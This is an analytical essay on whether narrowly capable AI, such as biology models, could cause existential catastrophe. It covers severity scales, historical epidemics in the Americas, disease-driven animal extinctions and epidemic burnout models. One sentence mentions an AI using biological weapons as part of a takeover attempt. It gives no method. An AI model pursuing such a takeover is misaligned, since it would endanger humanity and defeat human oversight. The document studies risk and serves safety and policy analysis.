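# How severe could a catastrophe caused by narrowly capable AI be?

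## What counts as narrow AI, and what counts as an existential catastrophe?

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) performs at an expert or superhuman level in one or a few fields and has no broad competence outside them. A system that is very good at biology could help people cause mass death long before anyone builds a machine that outperforms humans in every field. It is an open question whether such a catastrophe could be severe enough to cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The answer affects how governments, AI companies and charities should divide money and talent between the hazards of narrow AI and those of far more general systems.

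Suppose a hostile group uses a specialised biology model to make a disease that the group could not have made unaided. The model has no goals. It produces predictions when somebody runs it, and people supply the motive, do the practical work and decide to attack. Nobody controls the disease once it spreads. Now suppose instead that a general superintelligence, acting on its own, pursues goals its developers never intended, and human survival interferes with those goals. It could observe how people respond and change its plans. Either case might kill billions, but it is much less clear whether the disease could kill everyone with nobody directing it.

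The hostile group has at least one real precedent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons with the explicit aim of causing human extinction. The paper adds that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability to carry out such plans, but that this could change as biotechnology becomes more accessible.

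### Narrow abilities and general products

A grading scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), separates a system's breadth from its depth. A system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert if it outperforms more than 90%, virtuoso if more than 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. AlphaFold, the usual example from biology, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it as more accurate at that task than the most capable scientists.

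Many writers use "narrow AI" more loosely. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes voice assistants, image-recognition software and anything else that developers train for a specific task or family of tasks. Voice assistants do not threaten civilisation, so the debate about catastrophe concerns only the most capable of these systems.

A general superintelligence, by contrast, exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, including long-range planning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, describing a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It also cautions that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. The claim that a superintelligence would cause extinction therefore needs an argument, as it does for narrow AI.

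Today's leading products fit neither category well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their capabilities as "jagged". The same systems that write code and answer expert-level science questions can fail to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports overall scores of 27% for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, released in 2025, on a framework that covers ten cognitive domains. Such models do well in mathematics and general knowledge but badly in long-term memory storage.

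A general-purpose product can thus have a dangerous narrow ability while being mediocre at other tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. "Narrow" therefore describes the ability that does the damage, and only sometimes the product that contains it. A workable test is whether the system would have caused the same harm without its other abilities. For example, if a chatbot's help with biology leads to harm, the case is narrow if that harm would have followed even if the chatbot were useless at law, chess and strategy.

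Snyder-Beattie's undated essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* lists several routes to existential catastrophe, including an AI that uses biological weapons as part of an attempt to take over. The weapon is biological, but the plan depends on a system that can pursue a takeover, so under the test above this case belongs with general superintelligence.

### A scale of severity

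Millett and Snyder-Beattie sort biological threats into six loose and overlapping levels. They draw on the history of biological crime, terrorism and warfare for the lower levels.

| Level | Deaths | Assumed frequency | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Up to tens | About one a year | The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States: 17 infections, 5 deaths |
| Event | Tens to thousands | 10% chance a year | Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns: 330 casualties on average |
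| Disaster | Thousands to tens of thousands | 1% chance a year | One Japanese attack that set off a regional outbreak: an estimated 30,000 deaths |
| Crisis | More than a disaster, fewer than a global catastrophe | – | – |
| Global catastrophe | 100 million | – | None from an attack |
| Existential catastrophe | Everyone | – | None |

Evidence quickly becomes scarcer at higher levels of severity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, and call the data sparse and sometimes controversial. They have no cases for the two highest levels, so their probabilities for those levels come from a survey and from models.

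The steps are also very uneven. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a world population of seven billion, so extinction means seventy times as many deaths as their threshold for a global catastrophe. An event could kill one billion or five billion people and still fall between the top two levels. If narrow AI could not cause extinction, the worst catastrophe it could cause may well fall in that gap, and so be far worse than anything in the table's last column.

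Researchers also disagree about where a global catastrophe begins. Bostrom and Ćirković, whose definition *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* adopts, include an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths, and leave the range between vague. COVID-19 qualifies, since *For the Good of the Globe* puts worldwide excess deaths at around 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, though this is far below 100 million. *Climate Endgame* (2022) uses thresholds of 10% and 25% of the world population and acknowledges that they are partly arbitrary; a loss of 10% has a precedent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use a figure of about 10%, but they count everyone affected, not only those killed.

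Another approach doesn't use a death toll. Schoch-Spana and colleagues, whom *For the Good of the Globe* quotes, define a global catastrophic biological risk as the risk of a disaster that governments and the private sector together can no longer contain. Estimates of "catastrophic risk" therefore can't be compared without first checking their definitions, because one author's global catastrophe can be more than a hundred times deadlier than another's.

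### Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The top level of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's scale covers only extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the broader definition into three endpoints, which can overlap and need not occur in a particular order.

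Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that kills billions has not caused extinction while anyone is still alive, even if the few survivors cannot sustain a population. To conclude that extinction will follow, one has to make further assumptions about biology and the technology that remains.

Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery need not bring back present institutions or technologies. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, so permanence is hard to establish. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent needs to explain why recovery will remain impossible, beyond pointing to how long the collapse has lasted.

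Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and well off. Ordinary delegation to machines does not count as long as people can still take decisions back. Disempowerment could happen without a pandemic or any sudden disaster, and whether narrow systems could cause it is a separate question from whether they could cause a biological catastrophe.

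Deaths alone therefore cannot measure existential severity. A pandemic that killed six billion of the world's eight billion people would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if enough farmers, engineers, libraries and seed stocks remained for the survivors' descendants to rebuild within three centuries. A permanent loss of human control over the future would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and everyone prospered. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even two disasters with the same death toll can differ in existential severity, if one leaves knowledge and the ability to organise intact and the other permanently destroys both.

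*Climate Endgame* identifies a weakness in the definition: nobody can say what counts as a loss of "potential" without first settling which long-term values matter. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the judgement is partly normative, at least for disempowerment. The objection applies much less to extinction. Irreversible collapse falls in between, because people have to agree on what a viable civilisation would need.

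A short formula from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to locate the dispute. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let *Q* be the probability that, once it has happened, humanity avoids all three endpoints. The probability of an existential outcome that includes such a catastrophe is then

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

Existential outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, are counted in a separate term. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is 5%. If the chance that a catastrophe would not be existential, *Q*, is 99%, the existential risk is 0.05%. If *Q* is 90%, the risk is 0.5%, ten times as much. People who think there is a limit to how much harm narrow AI can do are making a claim about *Q*, and they can still think that *p* is alarmingly high.

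### What an "upper bound" can mean

An upper bound on severity is the worst outcome a given cause can produce, or the worst it can produce with more than negligible probability. People use the phrase for three claims of very different strength.

The weakest argument for a limit on severity is that nothing worse has happened. The deadliest biological attack in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data killed an estimated 30,000 people, but that maximum comes from a short and patchy record and doesn't rule out a larger attack. The record is even less informative about extinction, because any species able to examine its past must have survived, however great the danger was.

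A much stronger claim is that the process stops itself or reaches a physical limit. An epidemic, for example, can run out of people to infect. As an example of a physical limit, Snyder-Beattie notes that if all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, the atmosphere would still hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen. The great advantage of such a bound is that it does not depend on what has happened before, but it does depend on the mechanism in question. The oxygen figure rules out rapid suffocation but not starvation, which needs its own calculation. Snyder-Beattie cites work by a colleague, Adin Richards, which found that emergency food production from natural gas could keep hundreds of millions of people alive even if every crop vanished at once. If that is right, starvation would stop short of extinction but could still kill billions of people.

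The remaining claim is that worse outcomes are possible but very improbable. Snyder-Beattie infers from humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below about one in a million, a figure best read as a yearly rate. This inference works only if future hazards resemble past ones, and an engineered disease would not. Snyder-Beattie assigns more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology, so the one-in-a-million figure leaves out nearly all of that risk, including the risk from AI-assisted biology.

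These senses are easy to confuse. "No pandemic has ever come close to killing everyone" describes the past, but listeners may take it to mean that no pandemic could. A claim about narrow AI needs to be based on either a mechanism that would also work against an engineered disease, or a probability that isn't drawn only from the record of natural diseases.

For disease, any such argument depends mainly on two quantities. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. It is usually lower than the case fatality ratio, which counts only diagnosed infections.

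Disease alone would cause extinction only if it infected nearly everyone and killed nearly everyone it infected. A pandemic that infected 90% of eight billion people and killed 90% of those it infected would leave about 1.5 billion alive.

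## How close have epidemics come to killing whole human populations?

The pandemic in that example would kill 81% of the world's people. No recorded epidemic has killed close to that share of the world's population, but some individual peoples lost 90% or more of their members, mostly in the Americas after Europeans arrived. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite several of these losses as a reason not to rule out extinction by disease.

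### Death shares in large epidemics

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) lists the share of the population that died in each of eight "virgin-soil" epidemics, meaning outbreaks among people with no previous exposure to the disease. The table below adds the Plague of Justinian, using a figure from *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, using the range that researchers commonly give. The higher figure for Iceland comes from the medical historian David Jones.

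| Epidemic | Population | Estimated share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 430 BCE | Athens | 25% |
| Plague of Justinian, first wave, 541–544 | Byzantine Empire | About 20%, heavily disputed |
| Smallpox, 735 | Japan | 30% |
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | Europe | 30–50% |
| Smallpox, 1520 | Mexico | 30–50% |
| Cocoliztli, 1545–1548 | Mexico | 80% |
| Smallpox and measles, 1585–1591 | Inca territory | 30–60% |
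| Smallpox, 1707–1709 | Iceland | 20–36% |
| Malaria, 1830–1840 | Native peoples of the north-western United States | 87% |
| Influenza, 1918 | World | 1–5% |

Of these epidemics, the 1918 influenza spread most widely but killed the smallest share of people. It reached virtually every human community and killed more than 50 million people, but at least 95% of the world's population survived. The two largest shares are each from a single region, Mexico and the north-western United States, and the malaria deaths in the north-western United States built up over a decade.

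Most of the older figures are reconstructions, and the Plague of Justinian shows how far they can diverge. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, historians in the "maximalist" camp believe it killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the Eastern Roman Empire within a few years, or 15 to 100 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 25 million, which would have been more than 10% of everyone alive. The 20% in the table corresponds to only about 5.6 million deaths. Its originator applied an estimate of mortality in Constantinople to the whole empire, although a crowded capital may well have suffered more than the countryside.

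Mordechai and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, doubt that the plague was a demographic disaster. They looked for its effects in written accounts, legislation, coinage, papyri, inscriptions, pollen and burials, and found no clear independent link between these data and the outbreaks. Sarris (2021), in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'*, objects that some historians have made a concerted effort to play down the plague's importance. According to the University of Cambridge's account of his argument, he expects genetic evidence to change the picture further. Ancient DNA has already confirmed that the bacterium *Yersinia pestis* caused the plague, but DNA from a grave can identify only what killed that person, not how many others died. Even if the historians who give the highest death tolls are right, at least half of the empire's people survived.

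### The Americas after 1492

The largest known collapse of a population followed European contact with the Americas. Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates to estimate that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. For 1600, they used the median of earlier estimates, six million. The difference is 54.5 million deaths, or 90% of the original population.

Their interquartile range for the loss, 87% to 92%, reflects only uncertainty about the starting population, because they hold the number of survivors at six million throughout. They found just seven regional estimates of population or mortality for 1600 to 1650, too few to repeat the method they had used for 1492. Published estimates of the survivors across the hemisphere range from 4.5 million to 14.4 million, and the highest would imply a loss of 76%. Earlier scholars' estimates of the loss range from 40% to 95%, partly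 because they chose different dates.

Estimates of the share of the Caribbean's indigenous population that died depend heavily on how many people lived there in 1492. According to one review, 22,000 remained in 1570. Koch and colleagues note that this implies a loss of 99% if the original population was four million, a number that goes back to the friar Bartolomé de las Casas. Most scholars, however, put the original population between 300,000 and 500,000, which would mean a loss of 93% to 96% and a surviving share several times larger.

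The 90% also accumulated over more than a century and through many diseases. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major ones, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus. If each killed 30% of the people still alive when it arrived, the share left after all eight would be

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06,

a loss of about 94%, although no single disease had killed even a third of those exposed to it. Jones adds that a population can shrink this much with no dramatic epidemic at all, if deaths exceed births by 2% or 3% a year. A steady fall of 2.3% a year leaves 10% after a century. Jones accepts that many places did suffer sudden collapse. Still, the hemispheric total reveals very little about how lethal any one outbreak was, and that is what matters for a pandemic that people might start deliberately.

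### The Mexican epidemics of 1545 and 1576

The best candidate for a single epidemic that killed most of a large population comes from Mexico. A disease that Nahuatl speakers called *cocoliztli* ("pestilence") struck there in 1545 and again in 1576. Koch and colleagues report that the first outbreak killed 80% of the population, a figure they take from a 1948 study.

An 80% death rate from cocoliztli is probably near the top of the plausible range. If smallpox killed 40% of Mexicans in 1520 and cocoliztli killed 80% of the rest, 12% of the original population would remain. Koch and colleagues cite totals of 20 million before contact and 2.7 million in central Mexico by 1568, which imply that 13.5% remained. The two epidemics would therefore account for the whole decline without any deaths from war, forced labour or other diseases. Those deaths would fit the totals only if births made up for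 them. The outbreak of 1576 hit a population that was already a small fraction of its former size. By 1650 the population had fallen to about 1.5 million.

The bacterium *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes a typhoid-like fever, is one likely cause of the 1545 epidemic. Geneticists recovered its DNA from the teeth of people buried in a town in Oaxaca, in a cemetery that archaeologists link to that epidemic. Their method cannot detect RNA viruses, so another infection may have been spreading at the same time, and the findings are not enough to establish what caused the epidemic of 1576. Untreated fevers of this kind normally kill well under half of patients. If *Salmonella* was the main cause, either something made it far deadlier than usual or the estimate of 80% is too high.

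### Peoples who lost nearly everyone

The largest percentage losses come from small populations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that, among the peoples of what is now the north-eastern United States, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95%, and the Western Abenaki 98%. They take all three figures from a 1988 paper by Snow and Lanphear.

Bushnell (2019), a Vermont journalist and historian, reports Snow's estimate that roughly 10,000 Abenaki lived in present-day Vermont and New Hampshire before the epidemics, and that recurring outbreaks may have left only 250 in Vermont by the mid-1600s. Nobody counted the Abenaki beforehand. No direct figures exist for deaths in Vermont either, because the Abenaki had no written language and Europeans rarely visited, so scholars extrapolate from better-documented places nearby. The decline followed a long series of outbreaks,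 the first of which reached the region in 1535.

The historian Colin Calloway thinks that 250 is too low. The Abenaki had long left their villages in times of trouble and scattered into small bands, so Europeans could easily have mistaken an empty village for one whose people had died. Many Abenaki also turned up as refugees in French mission villages in Canada. Calloway nevertheless accepts that mortality may have reached 90%. That would leave five times as many survivors as 98% mortality, which matters for whether a population goes extinct.

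The evidence for the Massachusett is somewhat better. An epidemic struck coastal New England between 1616 and 1619, and Daniel Gookin, a colonist who later interviewed survivors, estimated that 90% had died. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, gave the same figure and repeated a claim of 95%. Bushnell reports a modern scholarly estimate of about 75%. Nobody has identified the disease, but candidates include smallpox, plague and leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that rats carry. Booss (2019), in *Survival of the Pilgrims*, points out that the epidemic devastated the Wampanoag but spared their neighbouring rivals, the Narragansett.

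A report from the 1630s comes closest to describing near-total mortality in a single outbreak. William Bradford, the governor of Plymouth Colony, heard that smallpox had killed about 950 of the 1,000 inhabitants of a village on the Connecticut River, and that the survivors were too few to bury the dead. His account is secondhand, and some villagers may have fled, but the figure is in line with later estimates for the region. Disease can probably kill 95% of a village in one season if everyone falls ill at once and nobody is well enough to fetch water or food.

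At least one people, the natives of the Bahamas, did disappear entirely, according to Jones. But Spanish raiders had carried many of them off as slaves, so their extinction doesn't show that disease alone could kill a whole population.

### Lack of immunity or the effects of conquest?

The relevance of these losses to a future pandemic depends on why so many people died. Alfred Crosby, the historian who popularised the term "virgin-soil epidemic" in 1976, wrote that populations without previous contact with a disease are "immunologically almost defenseless". If this lack of immunity was the main cause, a new pathogen could kill a similar share of people worldwide, because nobody would have been exposed to it before. If the deaths owed more to war, enslavement and hunger, a pandemic that didn't accompany a conquest should kill a smaller share.

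Jones argues that "no immunity" combines several claims. One is that Native Americans lacked protective genes that Europeans had evolved. He thinks Europeans hardly had time to evolve them, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century and plague arrived in force in the fourteenth. The geneticist James Neel studied a measles outbreak among the isolated Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil in 1968 and found high mortality but no innate susceptibility. The immunologist Francis Black later found that the Yanomami and other isolated peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines.

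Black proposed instead that populations were vulnerable because their members were genetically similar. A virus that has adapted to one person's immune system may do more damage in the next person if their immune systems are alike. Jones calls this plausible but speculative. Koch and colleagues, citing later work, report no evidence that genetic differences affected the severity of the epidemics.

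Lack of exposure in childhood is a better-supported explanation, and it applied to Europeans too. Iceland had too few people for smallpox to circulate permanently, so when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, most adults had never had it. Jones estimates that it killed 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year, or about 36%; Koch and colleagues give a lower share. Because Icelanders were not being conquered or enslaved, their losses are a fair guide to what smallpox can do to a population with little immunity in the absence of conquest, and those losses were well below 90%.

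Living conditions probably account for much of the difference. Jones reports that 80% of the English colonists at Jamestown died between 1607 and 1625 from malnutrition, disease and despair, although they came from a population with long exposure to European diseases. Smallpox killed nearly 40% of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. Among Native Americans, losses varied widely between places exposed to the same diseases. After contact, the population fell by 98% on the Peruvian coast and by 71% in the highlands. The Peruvian region of Huamanga lost only 20% between 1532 and 1570, and the Navajo population grew steadily after Europeans arrived.

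Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause of the collapse and the other causes as amplifiers. Jones agrees that disease was the dominant cause, but he thinks the genetic contribution is probably unknowable, because Europeans and Americans had mixed for centuries before anyone could study it. He concedes that the high baseline could equally reflect a shared genetic weakness or a shared experience of hunger and disruption.

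The evidence from the Americas fits a combination of disease and colonialism better than either cause alone. New diseases struck adults and children together, fields went unplanted, hungry survivors caught the next infection, and birth rates fell. Some of this could have happened without conquest, and a severe enough pandemic today could also disrupt food supplies and medical care, so the American experience cannot be dismissed as a product of colonialism. But the slave raids, the forced relocations and the century of successive new diseases have no obvious counterpart in a single modern outbreak.

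### From one people to the whole species

If the whole world suffered the 98% loss that Snow estimates for the Abenaki, 160 million of its eight billion people would survive. They would probably be the hardest to kill, because the last survivors would tend to be the most isolated or the most resistant.

The worst local cases are also a poor guide to the average. Hundreds of peoples met European diseases at different times and under different conditions, and the three that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite stand out for their extreme losses. In a village of 1,000, a bad winter and a shortage of healthy carers can make a severe epidemic kill nearly everyone. A global epidemic could do the same only if such local misfortunes coincided in every inhabited place, and in 1616 they did not even extend from the Wampanoag to the Narragansett.

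The American cases establish a more modest conclusion, that nothing in human biology guarantees that 50% or even 10% of a population will survive. They also show that several diseases together can kill a larger share of a population than one alone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make this second point too, and it is the more directly relevant to deliberate attacks because an attacker could use more than one pathogen.

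### Does humanity's survival so far count as evidence?

People who doubt that disease could cause extinction often point out that humanity has survived every epidemic so far. This argument seems strong at first. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 each year, humans would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. They did survive that long, so the risk was presumably much lower.

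But people could only ever have observed a record of survival. If a billion planets each had a species like ours that faced this risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, about two of those species would still exist after 200,000 years. Historians on both planets would see an unbroken record of survival and wrongly conclude that the danger had always been tiny. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and on this view a record of survival cannot be evidence for a low risk over a high one.

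One reply is that the length of the record still matters. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, most people who ever lived on those billion planets would have lived in the first few tens of thousands of years of their species' history, but we live much later. This argument works only if a species can produce people who ask the question early in its history. Humans took nearly their whole history to invent writing and statistics, which weakens the reply considerably.

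A better reply looks at disasters short of extinction. The selection effect hides these far less, because an epidemic that killed half of humanity would still have left billions of descendants who could know about it. If natural epidemics often threatened extinction, epidemics that killed half of humanity should have been even more common, but written history records none. This inference assumes that severity varies smoothly, with no jump from ordinary epidemics to ones that kill everyone. That assumption is reasonable for natural diseases but much less so for a designed pathogen.

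Most of those 200,000 years may also be irrelevant. Jones notes that smallpox, measles and influenza emerged with the first cities, only five or six thousand years ago. Before that, people lived in small, scattered groups, where such diseases had little chance to spread. By itself, survival over 5,000 years rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual extinction risk above 0.06%, or about 6% a century. The absence of near misses suggests that the true risk was far lower. Evidence from other animals avoids survivorship bias, because we can count the species that disease has wiped out.

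## Has disease ever driven a species extinct, and would the same conditions hold for humans?

Disease has probably driven some species extinct, but well-documented cases are rare. Smith and colleagues reviewed the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List in 2006 and found that disease had contributed to 31 of the 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500, or 3.7%. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) argues that such counts are too low. Few people have monitored wildlife for disease, and many pathogens are hard to detect. Once a species is extinct, researchers can't test whether a pathogen kills it. Disease also tends to strike alongside habitat loss or invasive species, which leave more obvious traces.

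The evidence can also overstate the role of disease. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013) reports that Smith and colleagues looked at 223 critically endangered species that the Red List describes as threatened by disease, and found no conclusive evidence for that threat in the overwhelming majority of cases. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the percentage.

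One of the few certain cases is a Polynesian land snail, *Partula turgida*. A parasite killed the last known individuals in a captive colony at London Zoo. But an introduced predatory snail had already wiped out the species in the wild, and MacPhee and Greenwood point out that a colony that small could easily have died out for some other reason.

### Island rats and island birds

The best evidence that disease drove a mammal species extinct comes from Christmas Island, a 135-square-kilometre island in the Indian Ocean. It had two native rats, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat, which early collectors called abundant. In 1899 a ship accidentally brought black rats to the island, and within nine years both native species were gone. Shortly before Maclear's rat disappeared, people saw sick ones crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist H.E. Durham suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood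 parasite, that the black rats' fleas might have carried.

A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested Durham's idea on museum specimens. They searched 21 rats for trypanosome DNA and found it in six, including one that Durham had reported as infected. Five of the six samples matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of black rats. Three bulldog rats collected before black rats arrived tested negative. MacPhee and Greenwood, who both worked on the study, later called it the only study to meet the standard for identifying disease as the main cause of a mammal species' extinction.

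Even this evidence is circumstantial and comes from a handful of old skins. Only two of the six infected animals were native rats, and the researchers fully replicated the result for just one of them. Both were Maclear's rats, whereas all the earlier specimens were bulldog rats, so the study has no before-and-after comparison within a single species. Most black rats survive the parasite, and nobody can now find out how often it killed the native ones. The black rats might instead have wiped out the native rats by eating them or competing with them for food. Wyatt and colleagues reply that black rats coexist with another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, and that Christmas Island's native shrew, which a rat trypanosome would not be expected to infect, survived until at least 1985. Disease is still the most likely explanation.

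MacPhee and Greenwood count 18 bird extinctions that biologists link to disease, 16 of them in Hawaii. A mosquito that arrived there as early as 1826 spreads avian malaria and avian pox, and the native birds had never been exposed to either. The timing is uncertain. McCallum and colleagues describe at least 12 species that disappeared around 1900, when biologists first detected the malaria parasite on the islands. MacPhee and Greenwood place the main epidemics early in the nineteenth century but acknowledge that nobody observed them.

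Where the surviving birds live now is better evidence. Several native species persist only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. Transmission stops at about 13 °C, a protection that no lowland species had. McCallum and colleagues warn that 2 °C of warming would push the 13 °C limit above the top of the present forest on the island of Hawaii.

### Frogs and the chytrid fungus

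Chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians, shows that disease can also cause extinctions on continents. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* causes nearly all the known damage. It originated on the Korean peninsula, and the trade in live amphibians spread it around the world during the last century.

*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) used the Red List, published research and expert judgement to estimate that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of all those described. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, more than a decade before anyone identified the fungus, so most of the evidence is retrospective.

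Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce these results from the published data. Scheele and colleagues had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone up to careful sampling before and after a decline. When Lambert and Womack's team recreated the grades, more than half of the species changed category, and many fell to expert opinion alone. The team could not clearly confirm the highest grade from the references for over three-quarters of the 23 species that had received it. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) called this reassessment "narrow" in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* and stood by the figure of 501.

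The count is therefore in doubt, but Lambert and Womack do not dispute that the fungus has done great harm. Scheele and colleagues also describe sudden mass deaths in undisturbed habitats, which habitat loss cannot explain. If even a quarter of the 90 extinctions are real, one pathogen has wiped out more than 20 vertebrate species within about half a century.

The worst-affected species tended to have small ranges and live in wet places that suit the fungus. Widespread species declined less, perhaps because part of their range was too warm or dry for the fungus. Of the 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 show early signs of recovery, but most of these are small increases in single populations.

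### Species that survived severe epidemics

Many other species have lost most of their members to disease without going extinct. Brand (2014), in *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research*, reports that plague can kill more than 90% of the prairie dogs in an outbreak. Plague, the same disease as the Black Death, reached North America around 1900, so prairie dogs have lived with it for over a century.

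The saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, lost about 60% of its population in 2015. Most saiga already carried the bacterium responsible, usually without harm, but it turned lethal during unusually warm and humid weather. Two years later a virus from livestock killed 80% of the saiga in Mongolia, according to Carlson, Brookson and colleagues (2025), in *Pathogens and planetary change*. The species has since recovered to more than a million animals.

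The release of the myxoma virus among Australian rabbits is the nearest thing to a deliberate attempt to destroy a mammal population with a disease. Scientists released it in 1950 to control the rabbits, which numbered in the hundreds of millions. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original one, because rabbits that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on. The rabbits also evolved resistance. Their numbers crashed and then partly recovered, and they are still a pest in Australia.

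Resistance spread through the rabbit population within years because rabbits can breed within months of birth. A comparable change in humans would take centuries, and a pandemic would be over long before then, so the rabbit case is only partly reassuring.

### Why most epidemics burn out

Epidemics usually stop before they have killed every host, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that an infected animal passes the disease to *β* × *N* others a day, where *N* is the number of healthy animals in the area and *β* measures how easily the disease spreads. If the animal stays infectious for *D* days, it causes

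*R* = *β* × *N* × *D*

new infections. At the start of the outbreak, when every animal is healthy, *R* equals R0. Biologists call this density-dependent transmission, because an animal in a crowded area infects more others than an animal in a sparse one. Each infection leaves one fewer healthy animal, so *N* falls and *R* falls with it. Once *R* drops below 1, the outbreak shrinks. If R0 was 3, this happens when a third of the animals are still healthy.

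Animals go on dying after that point, because those already infected continue to infect others for a while. The share *s* of the population that never catches the disease is the solution of

*s* = e^(−R0 × (1 − *s*)).

The table below applies this formula to eight billion people, under the pessimistic assumptions that everyone in the world mixes at random, nobody changes their behaviour, and every infection is fatal.

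| R0 | Share still healthy when the outbreak starts to shrink | Share that never catches the disease | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 42% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 33% | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 10% | 0.005% | 360,000 |

In the model, the number of survivors never reaches zero, but it falls very quickly as R0 rises. Measles has an R0 above 10, although it kills only a small share of those it infects. The model supports the claim that epidemics tend to stop short of extinction, but very few people could be left. Most of the reassurance must come from differences between real people and the model's assumptions: real people do not mix at random, they avoid infection when they can, and some who fall ill recover.

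MacPhee and Greenwood reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. A disease that quickly kills nearly every animal it infects would soon run out of hosts, because the remaining animals would be scattered or immune. They think a single epidemic could drive a species extinct only under the most extreme conditions. Carlson and colleagues agree that a virulent epidemic is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but warn that it can leave a population small enough for something else to wipe out.

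Some diseases do not fit this model. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviews how a disease can drive its host extinct. In field studies, the most commonly cited factors are a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, meaning another host or a part of the environment in which the pathogen persists. Extinction also becomes possible if animals keep infecting each other at the same rate even as their numbers fall.

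### Small starting populations

The same death rate is far more dangerous to a small population than to a large one. On an island with 1,000 rats, a disease that spared 0.7% would leave seven. A few accidents, or a season in which all the young happened to be male, could then end the species. This is one reason so many of the known cases come from islands. Another is that island animals have usually had little exposure to diseases from elsewhere.

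Humans are abundant and live on several continents, and no mammal with both of these traits is known to have been driven extinct by disease. MacPhee and Greenwood put the smallest viable population of an animal at roughly 50 to 500. To leave fewer than 500 people alive, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 16 million.

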